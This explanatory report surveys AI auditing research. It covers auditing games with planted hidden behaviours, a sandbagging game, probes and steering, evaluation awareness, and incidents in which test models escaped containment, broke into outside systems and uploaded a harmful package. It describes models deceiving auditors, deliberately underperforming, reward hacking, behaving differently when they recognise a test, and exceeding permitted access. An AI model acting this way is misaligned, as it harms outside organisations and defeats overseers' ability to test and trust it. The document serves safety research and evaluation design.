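People who have played an auditing game know the answer, so they can't play it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the investigation to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh as often as needed. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

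The investigator could always chat with the target over several turns and write the target's system prompt. In most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A judge model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
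|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that make the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the start of the reply already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the investigator the results. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, so most of the gain came from the number and variety of the prompts. These results weaken the case for conversation as well as the case for inspection, since an investigator who mostly chatted missed nearly two-thirds of the behaviours. The three tools don't need the target's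 weights, but they do need an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format, which ordinary chat websites don't offer.

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) and the logit lens, an older and simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. They helped with one group of targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate for this group from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with targets that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points with targets that had received the stronger training against confession.

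These averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One group of targets was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the user brought up specific legislation. On one of these targets, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14. Two of the behavioural tools raised the figure to 15, so in this case both inspection and a broader set of prompts found what chat alone usually missed.

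Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the investigator find it. When the helper model's prompts made two of the targets write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated staff of different companies, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on the other.

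### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools supplied relevant evidence when tested separately but did not improve the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two-thirds of the runs where the text-completion tool was available, the investigator never tried it. When it could write the beginning of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

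Some tools also distracted the investigator from better lines of enquiry. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions. With the Petri summaries, the investigator identified targets that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But its successes in identifying targets that withheld information out of concern for animals fell from 60 to 37. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them.

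Even with good evidence, the investigator sometimes failed to work out what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

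A better investigator might close much of this gap. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study began, and a human expert or a current model might have recognised what the programming features meant. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect the investigator's ability. Any of the tools could also score well despite producing many false suspicions, because every target had a planted behaviour, the investigator knew this, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty.

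### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a harder game that did penalise false alarms (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Three or four investigators received five models and their scores on a set of tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The other three were harmless, but the organisers had given two of them odd habits to mislead the investigators.

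The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. After each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. They received no feedback on their estimates between phases.

| Model | Truth | After reading, prompting and probes | After further training |
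|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model out of five correctly after the first phase and two after the second. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one. Even so, the investigators wrote after the first phase that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

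The behavioural methods misled the investigators most. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. They most suspected Yew, a copy of the trusted model they had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. Because they expected a larger model to do better, Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. They also tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one, but Cedar improved less than Yew. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, and the investigators never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

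Oak's 93% was partly luck. The investigators were 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of computer security challenges, the only test where it was. But they were also 92% confident, wrongly, that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test.

The probes did better. They used the method of Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues to look for signs of deception, and Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and had some good reasons. The probes also gave high scores to Baobab's double negatives and its habit of repeating multiple-choice options. They didn't work at all on Oak. When the investigators told Oak to underperform, the probe scores did not rise. Maple's scores looked high too, but only because the investigators had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations.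 A larger and more varied set would have prevented that false alarm.

Further training was the most useful method. The investigators trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer from the test, then measured its score on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose sharply wherever it had been sandbagging. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's security challenges, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

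Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on a difficult science test, so the investigators continued to suspect it. The trusted model gained ten points on a reasoning test from a single coding example, as much as from an example of that test. So an improvement of that size after training on another subject is weak evidence that a model was holding back. A large improvement is also a poor measure of how much a model was holding back. For example, Oak had been hiding about 13 points, not the 35 its improvement suggested.

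Taylor and colleagues conclude that it is easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A developer could train every model on a few correct answers before a capability test and use the higher score, without deciding whether the original score was deliberately low. The researchers expect this might not work as well on a model that began sandbagging for reasons of its own.

The game gives some support to inspection, because the probes picked out Cedar, which the investigators had cleared after reading its transcripts and trying different prompts. But the rules favoured inspection, because the organisers could train their models to defeat behavioural tests but not probes or other internal detectors. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the investigators used only transcripts and prompts, and they caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and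 raised no false alarms. The two games involved only ten models altogether and one team of investigators, so neither can show how often any method would succeed.

### How the planting affects the result

Researchers deliberately trained all these models to have their faults. Faults that arise from ordinary training might be easier or harder to see. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by planting the same harmless quirks in several ways. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines when discussing the military. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity.

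The results varied greatly with how the researchers planted the quirk. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 41.1% of cases on average across the trained models. The figure was only 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the original developer's own training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was 16.3% when a different model acquired the quirk only by learning from a trained model's outputs. Most of the successes also depended on comparing the model with its earlier, unaltered version, which an auditor may not have.

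Realistic models were not always harder to read, however. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured how much of the original model's ability remained after a fault was planted. Some models could no longer hold a normal conversation, which makes them poor substitutes for a commercial product. They also reanalysed 19 of the models with baking, food and submarine quirks, and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Both realistic training and the damage from crude training may therefore hide a quirk. All these models had only about a billion parameters, and results could differ for larger ones.

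Wang and colleagues also used multiple-choice medical questions to plant biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model. One bias made it more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another led it to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third lowered the dose for Asian patients. They audited 163 versions, three times each. An automated investigator first saw ten of the model's biased answers. It then had 15 turns to ask questions, and could spend two turns on a reading from an internal tool.

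The investigator was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. Honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all improved its results on race, but steering lowered its average score on age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. In conversation, without internal tools, the investigator did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). An auditor would want internal tools mainly for models that don't mention the bias, but these results give little reason to expect the tools to help reliably with those models.

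### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of realism by studying behaviours that had arisen in ordinary training. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for anything unexpected in the replies. Claude then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

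Researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. The input names apparently misled it, since it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies when the researchers renamed the inputs a and b.

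Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a test with known answers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did this with and without internal tools. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if by 15 or less.

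Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (which describe internal activity in ordinary prose) did not improve the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Samuel Marks, who had led the hidden-objective audit, supervised the study, so hostility towards the methods is unlikely to explain the negative result.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools did better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as activity unrelated to the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned, and similar strategies work on the model from the hidden-objective audit. In ordinary cases the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The tools generally detected the names and the mistake but not the connection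 between them. The prose descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The study tested explanations of behaviour that a conversation had already revealed, so it doesn't show whether internal tools could find a fault that nobody had seen. It also excluded steering, which alters the model's activity, because that would come close to running the experiment that the predictor had to forecast. Some defenders of the tools argue that they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between explanations. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data included translated questions with untranslated answers. Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour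 alone.

A method from November 2026 has given more encouraging results on unplanted behaviours, but it trains the model instead of reading its activity. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start with blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect. They train the model on these examples while allowing only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly. Their measure is

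R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is a judge model's rating of how strongly the replies show the behaviour.

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, a Chinese open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. However, other researchers had already searched through a very large number of prompts and found some that produced the false claims, but none that produced either of the other two behaviours. The new method's results matched those of that behavioural search but didn't add to them.

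Inspection compares more favourably with conversation when the faults are planted. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, and five matching models that never misbehaved. Ten standard attacks, repeated 100 times on each model, could not distinguish the two groups. Training 5% of the weights separated all five pairs. However, none of the attacks adapted to the model's replies, and a tester who happened to mention that nobody would review the replies could have seen the fault directly.

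The method also requires another model or behaviour for comparison, and it only tests for a particular behaviour that the auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Internal analysis in system cards

According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include internal analyses of what the models' text can't show, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it, considered how it would be graded, or had something like negative emotions that it didn't express. Most of these findings come with warnings about how far to trust them, because nobody can check them independently.

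Such a finding can change how a developer interprets a test even if nobody can fully confirm it. In the blackmail experiment, for example, researchers altered Sonnet 4.5's activity and learned that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Karvonen and colleagues left this kind of intervention out of their comparison, so their negative result doesn't count against it.

The behavioural test supplied the scenario and the result, and the intervention on the model's internals helped explain that result. Researchers looking only at the internals would have had no particular reason to ask about blackmail.

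### A test that could settle the matter

The best test would use faults that arose in ordinary training and that the investigators had never heard of. When staff or users discover a fault in a model, the developer could keep the faulty version, withhold the details from outside investigators if possible, and later give that version to teams who don't know what was wrong with it.

Half the teams would have only behavioural tools, including the large batches of varied prompts that performed so well in AuditBench. The other half would have the same tools plus access to the model's internals. All teams would have the same number of hours and computing budget, so time spent on inspection would leave less for conversation. About 100 audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. The audits would have to cover many different faults,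 because 100 attempts to find the same fault would reveal little about any other.

False alarms need to be handled separately, because nobody can certify that an ordinary model has no other faults. Each team could be required to explain how to reproduce the behaviour it reports in the unaltered model, and a referee could try it. A report based on an internal feature would count only if the predicted behaviour appeared. This rule would disadvantage inspection in cases where there may be no visible behaviour to reproduce, such as when a model secretly suspects it is being tested. Those claims would need an experiment on the model's internal activity instead.

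If the teams with internal access found clearly more faults, and no more of their reports failed the referee's check, inspection should become a regular part of audits. If both groups found the same faults, the money would be better spent on more varied prompts. The test would still cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed. Researchers will have to keep planting faults to test whether inspection can find the kind that leave no trace in use until they do serious damage.

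## Whether a model behaves in a test as it does in use

In the blackmail experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in every ordinary run, but it often wrote that the scenario was a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It weakens every behavioural test, static or interactive, because the tester wants to know how the model will act outside the test. This matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that draw on evaluations, as the think tank IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

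### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model fails at a rate f₁ when it believes it is in a test and at a rate f₂ when it doesn't. If it holds that belief in a share a of test cases and a share b of real ones, then

(failure rate in the test) − (failure rate in use) = (a − b) × (f₁ − f₂)

For example, a model might recognise 80% of test cases and mistake 5% of real cases for tests. If it fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise, its failure rate will be 1.8% in the test and 4.8% in use. More test cases would only make the 1.8% estimate more precise. The gap closes if testers get the model to suspect a test equally often in both settings, or if the model behaves the same whatever it believes. The formula leaves out every other difference between the two settings, so the real gap may be larger or smaller.

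OpenAI has found one case in which models behaved worse in a test than in use, whereas people usually fear that models behave better when they suspect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in the records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

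Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models often guessing wrong about what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they may have mistaken the warning for one of those instructions. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, and models may have guessed wrong mainly in confusing cases that were harder anyway. The researchers also acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

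The test was therefore a poor guide to how often these models respect warnings in production. It was still somewhat useful for comparing them, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. With only six models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Why contrived conversations give themselves away

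In its account of Petri 2.0, Anthropic follows Souly and colleagues in distinguishing two sources of clues that a model is being tested. Task-driven clues come from the behaviour under study. For example, to find out whether a model will abuse its authority, a tester has to give it unusual authority, which may itself look suspicious. Environment-driven clues come from faults in how the test is built, such as implausible messages from a user or contradictory results from a tool. Testers can fix these faults, but they can't remove task-driven clues without changing what they are testing.

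An ordinary question about ibuprofen gives a model almost no evidence of whether it is being tested, because patients and testers would word it the same way. An auditor model that invents a company, its staff and its files during the conversation can reveal the test at any turn. If each turn independently had a 5% chance of containing a giveaway, a 20-turn conversation would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. The author of a static test can at least check every line for giveaways beforehand.

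Models can recognise static tests too. When researchers at OpenAI asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Many of those tests consist of handwritten or deliberately tricky prompts that few real users would send. So whether a model recognises a test depends more on how contrived the test is than on how many turns it has, and interactive tests of agents tend to need a lot of contrivance.

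Each generation of models also recognizes tests more easily. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and obstacles that seem deliberate. A newer model may therefore recognize a test that an older one did not.

### Measuring awareness

The simplest measure is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. This captures suspicion that arose without prompting, but it requires access to the chain of thought. The count may be too low, because the chain of thought doesn't include everything that influences a model. If a developer rewarded a model for not mentioning tests, the count might also fall because the model learned to leave out its suspicion while still acting on it.

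Another approach is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues, whose work The Decoder describes in *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided equally between tests and real use, and between chat and tasks that involve tools. Nine models then judged each transcript, with the question worded five different ways. Including real conversations is essential, because otherwise a model that called everything a test would get a perfect score. Even a good score shows only that a model can tell the difference when asked, and it might never have considered the question unprompted.

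A tester with white-box access can use a probe, as in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). A probe can detect a distinction that the model never states in its output, but it may also respond to superficial features that test prompts share, such as a multiple-choice format. A single probe may also miss part of evaluation awareness, since reasoning about how someone will monitor or reward a task seems to draw on several overlapping processes, according to a summary in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*.

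A probe alone can't show whether the distinction affects the model's behaviour, but steering can, as it did in the blackmail experiment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on features that became more prominent in Sonnet 4.5 during its alignment training, several of which concerned fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Part of the improvement from that training may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

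### Making Petri more realistic

Petri 2.0 includes two changes meant to reduce clues in the environment that the target is being tested. A second model checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic's staff also revised the seeds by hand, adding names and places, removing remarks that implied nobody was watching, and moving the opportunities for misconduct to later, less conspicuous points.

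Anthropic tested both measures on ten models. For the Claude models, the median drop in stated awareness was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the checker alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so about half of the stated awareness remained when both measures were used. If the two measures worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51%, close to the 47.3% Anthropic found.

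The rate of misbehaviour hardly changed for most of the ten models. Suspicion may have had little effect on their conduct, or enough of it may have remained to have the same effect. Anthropic used stated awareness to guide how it wrote and revised the seeds, and has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced unstated awareness. A tester who keeps editing scenarios until a model stops mentioning tests may only be stopping it from saying that it suspects one.

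Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic version, apparently because they missed opportunities that now lay among routine material. A lower score for initiative may therefore mean that the test has become less sensitive. To find out, testers could count the runs in which each model opened the relevant file or message, and calculate the rate of misconduct from those runs alone.

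### Anthropic's risk report

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic treats models' awareness of being tested as a limit on what it can claim about them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, and that it measures this imperfectly. The models may also know more about how the company monitors them than it believes. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure, but it does not want its case for safety to depend on realism alone.

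The report connects awareness of being tested with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because someone told it to, or in order to be released or monitored less. The developer could then apply safeguards too weak for the model's real abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, experienced investigators found sandbagging very hard to identify.

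In one of the report's experiments, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the result on programming problems that had no honest solution. The model cheated significantly less when the prompt presented the problem as a test for cheating, often reasoning that the test rewarded restraint. Before this training, the label made no significant difference. Because only the label changed, the experiment is good evidence that the label caused the drop in cheating, though in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat.

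According to Mowshowitz, the report argues that awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's assessments of its models. He thinks it could undermine them considerably, especially if a model is dangerous. An example shows why he may be right. Suppose that 2% of models have a dangerous hidden tendency, that a harmless model passes an audit 95% of the time, and that a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the audit. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 2% to about 0.4%. If dangerous models recognise the audit 90% of the time and always pass when they do, a pass lowers it only to 1.9%. The audit would still be informative about ordinary faults, which a model has no reason to hide.

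### Tests that reached real systems

Realistic tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of hacking ability had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Those systems held the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

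Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. A later search found a fourth incident, in a run that the first review had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

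All four incidents Anthropic found happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The exercises were meant to measure the models' full ability, so the models ran without the filters Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic points out that such exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was not in itself clear evidence that it was real.

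Internet access and convincing targets make a test's results more relevant to real use, but they also allow a mistake in containment to harm outsiders. Sealing off the environment protects outsiders but makes it easier for the model to recognise that the environment is artificial. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against safety. Some precautions reduce realism only slightly, such as checking every connection before the test and monitoring the test while it runs.

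In these incidents, the models mistook real systems for parts of a test, which is the opposite of the usual worry. Anthropic suggests that models may have become biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because they spend much of their training in simulations. More convincing tests could make this bias worse if models learn from them that even very realistic settings are often fake.

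In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September it withdrew much of this excuse and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public library and repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

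The model's answers to direct questions were no more dependable. Researchers paused copies of the run and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged that they might 13% of the time when asked the ordinary version of the question, and 27% when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer. A tester would have got a different picture of the model's awareness from its reasoning than from its answers.

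The researchers also edited the transcript just before the harmful plan. Stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replies acknowledging that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. What Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings therefore had little to do with what it did there, and an intervention that makes a model mention tests less often may leave its behaviour unchanged. Anthropic cautions that the edited transcripts could not reproduce the original conditions exactly.

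Not all the models responded to the same kind of evidence. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target belonged to a real company but assumed that it had permission. Further signs that the company was real lowered the share of replays in which it engaged with the target only from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the share to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. A test that varied only the realism of the target would have missed the effect of telling the model that access was not permitted.

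The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A short test with the rules stated recently in the transcript would therefore have given far too favourable a forecast for a run lasting many hours.

### Replaying the incident in a simulation

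To find out whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents in a simulated environment, using its internal version of Petri. In the hacking exercise, a model could finish the task only by going outside the task's stated limits. In a second set of scenarios, models were given programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing the boundary of their isolated environment.

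| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking figures for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from 150 runs, so the margin of error is about seven points. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the two newer models, which were level. The models rank quite differently in the two columns, so neither column is a general measure of recklessness.

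Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. An action against an imaginary company harms nobody, so the models might simply have recognized an unconvincing test. Anthropic admits that its scenarios may have contained clues, such as messages supposedly from humans that read like a language model's writing. But the models might also have reached that conclusion because it allowed them to finish the task, as Mythos 5 seems to have done on the real internet.

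The result is less reassuring because it is unclear how often the newer models took the setting for real. If Opus 5 did so in 50 of its 150 runs and caused no severe harm in those 50, the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe harm when it takes the setting for real would still be about 6%. Like some other audits, this one looked for the worst a model might do, so the 31% doesn't estimate how often harm would occur in use.

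Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. A scenario can therefore distinguish models with different tendencies even when it shows signs of being a simulation.

### The case that no test before release is enough

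Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's. The main reason was that the company had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the set limits. It has since added such an exercise, but expects that other gaps in its coverage remain.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw kinds of failure during limited internal use that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened the safeguards and restored limited access. It concludes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

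Even with better coverage, a safe test differs from real use because the most harmful actions have no real consequences in it. A sufficiently capable model might detect this however well the testers hide it. The most important faults may also depend on an opportunity that only real use provides. Mowshowitz gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that it is not in training or in a test. No behavioural test that the model recognises could reveal this fault, so passing such tests, however many, is no evidence that the model lacks it.

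This argument means that tests can't guarantee how a model will behave in use, but they are still useful. The argument applies fully only to a model that reliably distinguishes tests from use and has a reason to behave differently. Mythos 5 failed the simulated exercise in 82% of runs even though it usually described the setting as fake, so awareness did not make it look safe. Such a failure shows that a tendency exists under at least some conditions, and developers can work on it. The scores in OpenAI's study of warnings also gave some indication of which models did better in production. A clean result is harder to interpret than a failure, and becomes harder still as models get better at recognising tests.

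### Replaying real conversations

One remedy for contrived tests is to take the inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the company's version, called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take anonymised conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. A judge model looks for misconduct in the replacements. The researchers use the share with each kind of misconduct to forecast how often it will occur after release, and the company can later check the forecast.

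The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried this on four models of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before seeing any data from real use. They analysed the other three models in retrospect. When the frequency of a fault changed substantially from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is barely better than chance.

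The comparison is slightly unfair to standard tests, because their designers choose difficult prompts to see how a model copes under stress, not to forecast how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI designed replay to make that forecast, and replay does it better. Replay also revealed that GPT-5.1 had been using its browser tool as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web, a fault nobody had thought to test for. It largely solves the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, since they showed about as much awareness of testing in replayed conversations as in real ones.

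Replaying a real conversation to a new model is a static test, yet it resembles real use more closely than an interactive audit with a simulated user. It cannot show how the conversation would have continued with the new model, because the user was responding to the old one. If the new model became slightly more flattering at each turn, testing one reply at a time might detect the first small increase but could not show how flattering the model would be after ten turns.

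Tasks that involve tools need a partly interactive test, because a new model may open a file that the old one ignored, and the record then contains no result to give it. OpenAI has another language model invent the result, based on a copy of the project's files and the recorded calls. An invented result may contradict the rest of the environment, which again gives the model a clue that it is being tested. Even genuine errors can make a model suspicious. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that tool errors and unexpected changes to a file, for example, make models mention a test, in real use as well as in replay.

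Replay can't measure very rare faults. If OpenAI divided the 1.3 million conversations equally among the four models, a fault that never appeared in one model's share could still occur in about one conversation in 108,000. At that rate, a product with tens of millions of daily conversations would produce hundreds of cases a day. The old conversations also contain few examples of uses that only a more capable model makes possible. OpenAI therefore relies on auditor agents for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

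Most outside testers have no access to a company's user conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) look at public chat collections as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Such collections would let outsiders repeat one another's work, but developers may have trained their models on them.

### What would show that test behaviour carries over

The most direct evidence would be a record of accurate forecasts. Before each release, a developer would publish the expected frequency of each kind of misconduct, with a margin of error, and someone else would compare it with what happened. Predicting the direction of change is a modest standard, but a method would still need at least 15 correct predictions out of 20 to do clearly better than guessing. Predicting the frequencies themselves would be more useful, because a forecast of 1% when the actual rate is 10%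 could get the direction right and still lead to a bad release decision.

Testers could also measure how much a model's behavior depends on whether it recognizes a test by running the same tasks with and without an explicit statement that the task is a test, as Anthropic did with its reward-hacking model. If the failure rate is the same either way, recognition probably has little effect on the result. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 8% would require about 1,060 runs of each version. Falsely assuring the model that the task is real is riskier, because models that learn to distrust such assurances might ignore a true one when it matters, and Mythos 5 stopped only when it was plainly told the truth.

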